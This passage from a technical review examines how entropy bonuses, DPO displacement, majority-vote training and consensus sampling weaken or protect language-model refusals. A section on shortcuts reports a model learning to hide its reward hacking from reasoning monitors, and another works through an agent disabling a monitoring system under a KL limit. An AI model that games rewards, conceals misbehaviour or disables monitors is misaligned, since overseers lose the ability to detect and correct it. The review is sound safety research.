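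With this gate, the models kept an average of 98.3 per cent of their greedy refusals at temperature 2. At least 98.1 per cent of the prompts that a model would have answered still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, and the median response to these prompts took only 2 to 4 per cent longer. Asking again also got past far fewer refusals, since a greedy refusal is nearly always the same on every attempt. The share of refused prompts that got a coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 per cent.

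Other defences kept refusals about as well but interfered more with harmless requests. One classifier, which reads the model's internal activations, switched to greedy decoding on up to 77 per cent of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered. With SafeDecoding, which steers the first two tokens towards a safety-tuned model's output, Llama refused 99.7 per cent of the harmful prompts in that set but answered only 33.9 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 86.4 per cent under the gate.

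The gate adds nothing if a model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding. It also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6 per cent of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under plain sampling at temperature 2, but only 68.5 per cent with the gate. The list of openings missed a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, often because they began by redirecting the user instead of apologising, though only about a fifth of the missed refusals turned into non-refusals.

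### The same request, asked again

Most safety tests use one response per prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much the result depends on random sampling. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings (five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1). Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

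When only the random seed changed, an average of 7.8 per cent of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and 19.4 per cent did at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent, so less predictable refusals did not mean more harmful answers on average. Larsen suggests that text generated at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Higher temperatures also flatten the model's output probabilities, which could make refusal more likely on prompts where the model had leaned towards complying, as well as the reverse.

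Part of the instability comes from ambiguous requests and part from the labelling. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. This was true of 89 per cent of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. The labelling model sometimes gave different labels to identical text, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 changes at temperature 0.

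Evaluators should draw more samples at higher temperatures. On Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Using three replies raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8 per cent. However, a majority label is little help in detecting rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful answer as with greedy decoding. The ranking of models also changed with more samples. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after 1,000 samples per request.

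### Rewarding randomness in training

*Safety Instincts* (2025) directly tests what happens when a model is trained to give more random outputs. Its method rewards low-entropy answers, on the grounds that refusals tend to have lower entropy than unsafe replies. Llama-3.1-8B withstood 72.1 per cent of attacks when the reward was reversed to favour uncertain answers, compared with 98.7 per cent under a related reward for confident answers. The reversed reward also made the model worse at mathematics and coding, so the damage was not limited to refusals.

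Developers more often add a small entropy bonus to some other reward, to keep the model trying different answers. Chen and colleagues explain how this can go wrong in safety training with GRPO, the method that compares sampled answers to the same prompt. In a group of $G$ answers, it gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Equal rewards make every advantage zero, which Chen and colleagues call advantage collapse. Eight harmful answers then teach the model exactly as much as eight refusals, which is nothing.

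If each answer is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is 99 per cent when $p$ is one half, 57 per cent when $p$ is 0.1, and 8 per cent when $p$ is 0.01. The signal is weakest on the prompts where the model most needs to change. In the experiments, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

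With the advantages at zero and only unsafe answers within reach, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus together flatten the reference distribution, as described earlier. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5, and an unsafe answer that was a hundred times as likely as another becomes only ten times as likely. Their proof that entropy cannot fall uses the fact that a variance is never negative:

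$$\frac{dH(\pi_\alpha)}{d\alpha} = -\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}\bigl[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr] \le 0$$

The measurements fit this account. On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training, while their semantic entropy, which measures variety in meaning rather than wording, kept rising.

The theorem assumes that the model can't reach a safe answer, so it doesn't show that the bonus creates harm. If the model can reach one, flattening the distribution may help. For example, if a prompt has one unsafe answer at 99 per cent and one safe answer at 1 per cent, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the safe answer to about 9 per cent. The chance that a group of eight samples contains both answers then rises from 8 to 53 per cent, so GRPO more often has a contrast to learn from.

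Entropy can even support safety when the reward reliably separates safe actions from unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies control problems outside language modelling, where breaking any constraint brings a large penalty. An entropy bonus then favours states that leave many safe actions open, so the controller stays farther from the constraint limits and copes better with random errors in its actions. GRPO provides no such penalty when all the answers in a group are equally unsafe.

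### Restoring a direction

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, pairs the best answers in each group with the worst and trains only on the three quarters of pairs with the largest differences. For every harmful prompt, it also trains the model on a prepared safe answer, so the model has a safe example to learn from even when all the samples are unsafe. It scores answers to harmful prompts on safety alone, and answers to benign prompts on safety, usefulness and honesty.

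The fourth part is an extra KL penalty that applies only to benign prompts and uses the model from before safety training as its reference. Staying close to that model is useful for ordinary questions, but on harmful prompts it would help preserve the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

On Qwen3-8B, the average error across three tests of harmful answers and one of mistaken refusals was 19.6 per cent before training. Ordinary GRPO lowered it to 15.5 per cent and Beacon lowered it to 1.9. Removing the prepared safe answers from Beacon raised the error to 4.7 per cent, and removing the selection of pairs raised it to 5.4. Removing the extra KL penalty, which limits drift, mostly affected mistaken refusals, which rose from 1.2 to 6.6 per cent. Here the penalty mainly protected helpfulness, while the safe answers and the selection of pairs did more to reduce harm.

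### Probability that leaks into the tail

An entropy bonus can also damage the text itself. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens at each step, nearly all of them wrong in context. The easiest way to raise entropy is to give each wrong token a little probability. The chance of picking at least one then grows with the length of the answer, as it does at high temperature. If the wrong tokens have a combined probability of 0.001 at each step, the chance of avoiding them all is 60 per cent over 512 tokens but under 2 per cent over 4,096.

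Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show the same dependence on length. On mathematics problems, a mild entropy bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt when the limit was 4,096. On a number puzzle, the strongest bonus lowered the model's score by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64 points, to zero, at 512. The range of safe bonus weights can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model safely with a weight of 0.001. At 0.005, the model's entropy exploded by step 40 and its output became mostly meaningless.

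Both groups respond by rewarding entropy only among plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues' method, Trust Region Entropy (TRE), measures entropy over either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99 per cent of the probability. The second version scored 67.0 per cent on the puzzle, compared with 64.1 per cent without an entropy bonus and 63.2 per cent with an ordinary one. Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to the steps where the model is most uncertain, and aim for the model's entropy at the start of training rather than the maximum.

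These methods keep training coherent much as truncation keeps sampling coherent, and they may pose the same risk to refusals, though neither group measured refusals. Suppose a refusal opening has 98 per cent of the probability and a compliant opening has 1.5 per cent. The 99 per cent rule counts both as plausible, so the bonus pushes them towards equality. It would spare the refusal only if that opening had at least 99 per cent by itself. A safety reward could counteract the bonus if some of the sampled answers differed in safety.

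## Where does probability go when a model becomes less confident?

An entropy bonus takes probability away from a model's favoured answers but does not control which other answers gain it. In the running example, suppose the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If harmless partial help gains the missing 0.20, the probability of a harmful answer stays at 0.02 and entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.68 nats. If the harmful answer gains it instead, its probability rises to 0.22 and entropy rises to 0.78 nats. Entropy rises by a similar amount in both cases, and trainers often neither choose nor check which answers gain the probability.

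### How training can lower the answer it prefers

In DPO, the current model enters the loss only through the log-probability gap between the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$,

$$\ln \pi(y^+) - \ln \pi(y^-)$$

and this gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose the preferred answer drops from 0.50 to 0.30 and the rejected one from 0.40 to 0.03. The preferred answer was 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one and is now 10 times as likely, so by the loss's measure training has succeeded. But all the other answers together have gone from 10 per cent to 67. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

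If training could adjust each answer's score separately, the preferred answer would always gain. It can't, because all the scores come from the same internal state. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden embedding, and holds another list $W_z$ for each token $z$. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add the results). When the answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the score of every token in proportion to

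$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The tokens that gain the most probability are therefore those that align with the difference between the two answers, and the preferred token may not be one of them.

A toy example with two invented entries per token shows how this goes wrong. The first entry measures how negative a word is, and the second is the same for every short reply, so No is (1, 1), Never is (2, 1) and Yes is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer No over Never moves $h$ in the direction (−1, 0), away from negativity. Each step of that length lowers the score of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, and raises that of Yes by 1.

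| Token | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Never | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | 46% | 86% |

No goes from 17 times as likely as Never to about 126 times, as training intended, and the model now says Yes. In a real model, training also adjusts the token lists themselves, which pushes the preferred token up, so displacement happens only when the effect in the table outweighs that push. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, the outlook for the preferred token worsens as this quantity grows:

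$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle + \sum_{z \ne y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two answers have similar embeddings, and the sum is large when the embeddings of likely alternatives align with the difference between the two answers' embeddings.

Their experiments were almost as simple as the toy example. They taught small models to reply with one word when asked whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability at any point in training, averaged over runs, each with a different prompt.

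| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The largest fall in probability was the harmless one, because the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. The size of a fall therefore doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. In the OLMo runs that trained the model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five training steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no", so stopping early would have left a much worse model than continuing.

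### Measuring similarity inside the model

A longer answer gives the model one hidden embedding before each token. Write $S^+$ for the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and $S^-$ for the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how closely the model's internal states for the two answers align, and the second subtracts the preferred answer's alignment with itself. If $S^+$ is (3, 1), a similar vector for the other answer, such as (4, 1), gives a score of 3, while an orthogonal one, such as (−1, 3), gives −10. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The exact theorem gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient, between −2 and 2. The score sets them all to 1 because most were positive,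 and this approximation needed an empirical check.

For that check, the researchers took groups of 512 answer pairs from two standard preference datasets, at five levels of the CHES score, and trained a model on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, for every model. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the probability of the preferred answers, as DPO is supposed to do. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final embeddings, had almost no power to predict displacement. A model can represent two answers differently even when they share most of their words, and can represent them similarly when they share few.

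The raw score has a length bias. Nearly all of a model's hidden embeddings point in broadly the same direction, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score and a long preferred answer subtracts many. Razin and colleagues divide by the lengths when they use the score to choose training data.

### Refusals lost while training to refuse

In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO only to make chat models refuse more. They took about 430 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and sampled two answers to each from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the two answers when both had the same label. After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct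 and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Both models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both answers were refusals. These pairs showed which wording the reward model scored higher but contained almost no information about safety. DPO still had to widen the gap in probability between two answers that the model represented in nearly the same way. Both answers became less likely, and some of the probability they lost went to answers that complied with the requests.

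Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. This fits the account less neatly, because the probability leaving those answers might have been expected to move to refusals. Their theory describes how fast the preferred answer's probability falls much better than where that probability goes, which they say is hard to characterise in general.

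Pairs of the same kind had the highest length-normalised scores. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, fewer than 20 pairs, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred answer also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less. Refusal rates also didn't fall with a different dataset, in which every pair set a human-labelled refusal against a human-labelled non-refusal and the answers came from many models. In practice, the two answers in a pair should differ in the property that the trainer cares about, which is fairly easy to arrange.

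Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does damage, and DPO has produced many well-behaved chat models, but later papers still treat displacement as a problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and changes the divergence to resist it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reorganises training into two levels. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle both images and text by constraining the preferred and rejected answers differently. *Suan* (2026) attributes displacement to the form of the gradient that most direct preference methods share. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical weakness of these methods and gives the loss of refusals as its example. It uses noisy pairs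 only as evidence about which direction is better, so that training doesn't have to fit each pair's gap directly.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Training can also move probability from one form of a bad behaviour to another that is harder to see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If training also rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping it.

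Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

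If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Open hacks would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80, while silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A count of hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement even though total hacking had increased.

In Google's comparison run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore a likely cause of the model's silence about hacking in the other run, though the evidence comes from one pair of small runs. The extra hacking may have another cause, since reinforcement learning often increases whatever the grader fails to catch. The safety property at risk here is the developers' ability to notice misbehaviour, which a harmful-response rate doesn't measure.

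### Giving the remainder to abstention

Lowering a model's confidence is much easier to defend if the designer decides in advance where the withdrawn probability goes. The obvious candidate is abstention, either declining to answer or asking a person for help. In the earlier example of two models that refused in different words, taking the smaller of the two probabilities for every answer and rescaling raised harm from 2 to 91 per cent. Before rescaling, those smaller probabilities add up to only 2.2 per cent. If the missing 97.8 per cent goes to abstention instead, harm stays at 2 per cent, even though the loss of confidence is the same.

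Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to the reference policy itself. They consider an agent that maximises a flawed reward under a KL limit that keeps it close to an imitator of trusted people. Training the imitator keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\Vert\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the limit keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\Vert\,\text{imitator})$ small. But safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\Vert\,\text{trusted})$, which can be infinite even when the other two are small.

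Suppose the trusted people would never disable a monitoring system, but the imitator has too little data on them to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.01. The imitator diverges from them by only 0.01 nats, which counts as excellent imitation. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and disables the system one time in a hundred. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 4.6 nats can disable the system every time.

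More data helps less than one would hope. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the trusted people's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behaviour, there is a rival that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs and maximises reward from then on. No record from before the event can separate the two. If the rival is $\Delta$ bits longer, it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight, so an agent can switch to its behaviour after the event at a total cost of at most

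$$\Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}$$

For $\Delta = 30$ that is 21 nats, and it covers the rest of the period over which the agent collects reward. The loophole requires an event that is simple to describe and hasn't happened yet. As the record gets longer, more of these events have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

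Real language models are not ideal Bayesians, and the silent-teacher experiment from the first section is the closest thing to a test of whether the theory applies to them. Even with a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent used most of it to shift towards empty replies. Ten nats is enough to multiply a probability by about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with nothing. If they are right, the imitator overestimated the probability of that behaviour and the agent exploited the error. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few replies, and further silence added very little, so longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies. A low average KL per token would have been falsely reassuring. The experiment doesn't confirm every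 step of the theory, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this setup.

### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen and colleagues' replacement is a pessimistic imitator. It ranks its hypotheses about the trusted people by how well supported they are, and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any surviving hypothesis gives it:

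$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(x)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the set of survivors. Unless the hypotheses agree completely, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The table shows an invented case with two surviving hypotheses about how a trusted assistant handles an email.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
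|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| File the email | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete the mailbox | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the deletion roughly the average probability, 5 per cent, and an agent with a KL limit of 3 nats could raise that to certainty. The pessimistic imitator gives the deletion zero probability, so no agent with a finite KL limit can do it.

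The general guarantee takes one line. If the true description of the trusted people, $\mu$, is among the survivors, then $\nu_\alpha(x) \le \mu(x)$ for every action, and a smaller denominator can only make a log-ratio larger. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\mu)$$

Any agent within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the trusted people. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true description is never discarded if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times its initial weight. If the designers initially gave the truth a weight of one in a million and want 99 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100 million. A threshold that low keeps many hypotheses under consideration, and each one can only lower the minimums and increase the requests for help.

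The guarantee depends on how safely the people it refers to act. The method closes the gap between the imitator and those people, but an agent can still take one of their rare harmful actions often, as it can under any other reverse-KL limit.

The imitator's requests for help take up human attention. Earlier work by Cohen and other colleagues showed that, as the imitator learns from the help it receives, the sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite. The probability must therefore approach zero, but possibly quite slowly. For example, a probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ meets this condition but still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit. In the worst case, the surviving hypotheses differ so much that every action gets zero probability, and the agent can only ask for help. How often it would ask in practice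 is unknown, because nobody has a workable approximation of the method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the surviving hypotheses. They are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

### Asking several models to agree

Consensus sampling takes a similar approach with models that already exist. Kalai and colleagues assume that a developer has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also sets a maximum number of rounds, $R$. The procedure needs only to sample answers and look up their probabilities:

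1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an answer $y$ from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
3. Return $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after $R$ failed rounds.

The risk guarantee follows from the arithmetic of one round. The chance of drawing $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average and leaves the average of the $s$ smallest, which can't exceed the average over any particular $s$ models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all unsafe answers and all rounds gives

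$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down. The exact abstention rate is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is calculated by averaging the $s$ smallest probabilities for each answer, then summing those averages over all answers.

Take two safe models and one unsafe one, with $s = 2$.

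| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Harmless partial help | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 3% |

If we picked a model at random and returned its answer, that answer would be harmful 31 per cent of the time. Under consensus sampling, Model C still often generates its harmful answer, but the sampler nearly always rejects it because the other two models assign it such a low probability.

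| Rounds | Abstention | Harmful answer | Guaranteed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 10% |

Allowing more rounds produces more answers but weakens the guarantee. This trade is good for Models A and B because they mostly agree. For the two models that refuse in different words, and so agree less, extra rounds greatly increase harm. With $s = 1$, one round gives 2 per cent harm and almost 98 per cent abstention. Harm rises to 18 per cent with ten rounds and to 91 per cent with unlimited rounds, the same as with rescaling, because each retry moves probability from abstention to the outputs the models agree on.

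This limitation is serious for free-form text. Suppose two safe models agree on what to say but prefer different words at 20 places, each using its own favourite 90 per cent of the time and the other model's 10 per cent. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which here is about 8 in a million. With $s = 1$, the sampler would need roughly 88,000 rounds for an even chance of answering, and the guarantee would then allow 88,000 times the safer model's risk. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, Kalai and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of abstaining to $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds, or 35 per cent after ten. Overlap that high is realistic for yes-or-no decisions and for tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. For long replies, Kalai and colleagues expect that developers would have to build in the overlap.

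Their test on a real model avoided the difficulty because two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the same image generator, which overlap perfectly. The third source hid a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the sampler never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstention fell from 37 per cent with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12 per cent. The third source was also easy to guard against because it gave each of its images a probability of 1. The method suits hidden messages and planted backdoors because independent safe models are unlikely to share them. It protects much less against jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

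Abstention is also a nuisance to users, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes it. The paper objects that consensus sampling abstains often, and that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can make safe answers harder to accept by giving them very low probabilities. Its version keeps the rejected candidates, and if all $R$ rounds fail it returns one of them. The risk bound then gains an extra term,

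$$(1-Z)^R \times \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large $R$, but a large $R$ also loosens the original bound. With a single round, the only rejected candidate is the answer just drawn, so the method reduces to picking a model at random. In the three-model example, harm goes back from 1 per cent to 31.

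## Is a model less safe when it grows surer of its own answers?

Flattening a model's distribution usually weakened its refusals, so sharpening it might strengthen them. But most training that sharpens a model also rewards it for something else, such as correct solutions or human approval, and that reward could account for any change in safety. A cleaner test is to train the model towards what it already tends to say, without any external reward.

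Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this with a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most frequent final answer becomes the label, and every sample that matches the label earns a reward. Nobody checks whether the label is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect. Suppose the winning answer has probability $p$, and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ holds the model near its current version. The best policy for that round raises the probability to

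$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would reach 64, 83 and 93 per cent over three rounds. Real training covers only part of the distance at each step, but the probability still tends to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning.

Other methods reward the model's confidence in each answer. He et al. used one of these to train a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of the answer it had favoured at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong.

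Training on self-generated text doesn't sharpen a model by itself, though. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr] = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

Training a model on its own answers makes it surer of them only if something in the process favours some samples over others. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions, with each answer used twice and unlikely tokens cut off during sampling, the entropy of its answers fell by 60 per cent. In a single run that used each answer once and sampled without a cutoff, entropy stayed flat. A vote or a confidence reward favours some samples much more directly.

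### What majority voting did to refusals

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt's label came from 64 votes, and training used no KL penalty. They then used an automatic judge to measure the rate of harmful responses to three sets of jailbreak prompts. Other researchers had tuned one of these sets, Llama Artifacts, to jailbreak Llama-3-8B.

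After 250 steps of training on competition mathematics alone, the rate had changed by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set. In the other, Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak, it improved, falling from 35 to 5 per cent.

The researchers then mixed jailbreak prompts into the mathematics and tested each model on other prompts from the same set.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
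|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour dominates. The row for Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this well: harmful answers became less common on the two prompt sets where they began as the minority and more common on the one where they began as the majority. (The paper's text lists slightly different starting rates for this model, 40 and 78 per cent.) The rest of the table supports only half of the conclusion. In all 12 cases where harmful answers began as the minority, their rate fell or stayed the same. In the three cases where they began as the majority, their rate rose once, barely changed once and fell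 to zero once.

### Why refusals can win a vote from behind

What the models voted on helps explain the case in which harm fell from 74 per cent to zero. TTRL was built for mathematics, where the vote is on the final answer, but in these experiments it was on the last token of each response. Refusals tend to vary less in how they end than harmful answers do, so a refusal was more likely to win the vote.

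Suppose 47 of the 64 samples are harmful and 17 are refusals. If the refusals all share one ending and the harmful answers are spread evenly over ten, no harmful ending gets more than 5 votes, and refusal wins with 17. Training then reinforces the refusals even though nearly three quarters of the samples were harmful. Khattar and colleagues use this difference in variety to explain why refusals grew more strongly than harmful answers. It could also explain the 74 per cent case, although that figure is an average over prompts and the votes would have varied from prompt to prompt.

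*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) confirms that refusals begin in unusually similar ways. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the most common opening accounted for about 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions and more than 20 per cent of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful requests began with the same four words.

This protection depends on how the trainer defines a vote. If a classifier had sorted the 64 samples into "refuses" and "complies", "complies" would have won by 47 to 17. In a further test, Khattar and colleagues gave no reward unless the winning label was a number, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals stopped increasing. This shows that the votes on jailbreak prompts had changed the refusals. More elaborate attacks got past this filter.

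### Close votes and luck

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be a bad one, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. For example, a model might refuse a prompt 55 per cent of the time. If each response is labelled as either refusing or complying, and coin flips settle ties, compliance wins the vote about 39 per cent of the time with 8 samples and 21 per cent with 64.

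Early votes matter most because each win makes the next one likelier. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, no answer that had reached 95 per cent ever lost its lead afterwards, across 1,792 questions. When two answers start close together and each has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

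$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the initial gap between the two scores, $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their simulations the runner-up won 30 per cent of the time. By the formula, steps a quarter of the size would reduce that to 15 per cent. In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update to a third answer can also tip the race.

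Hwang and colleagues didn't study refusals. If the same dynamics apply to refusals, a model that refuses a prompt only slightly more often than not could end up complying with it permanently if the first few votes happen to favor compliance.

### Harmless prompts and worse reasoning

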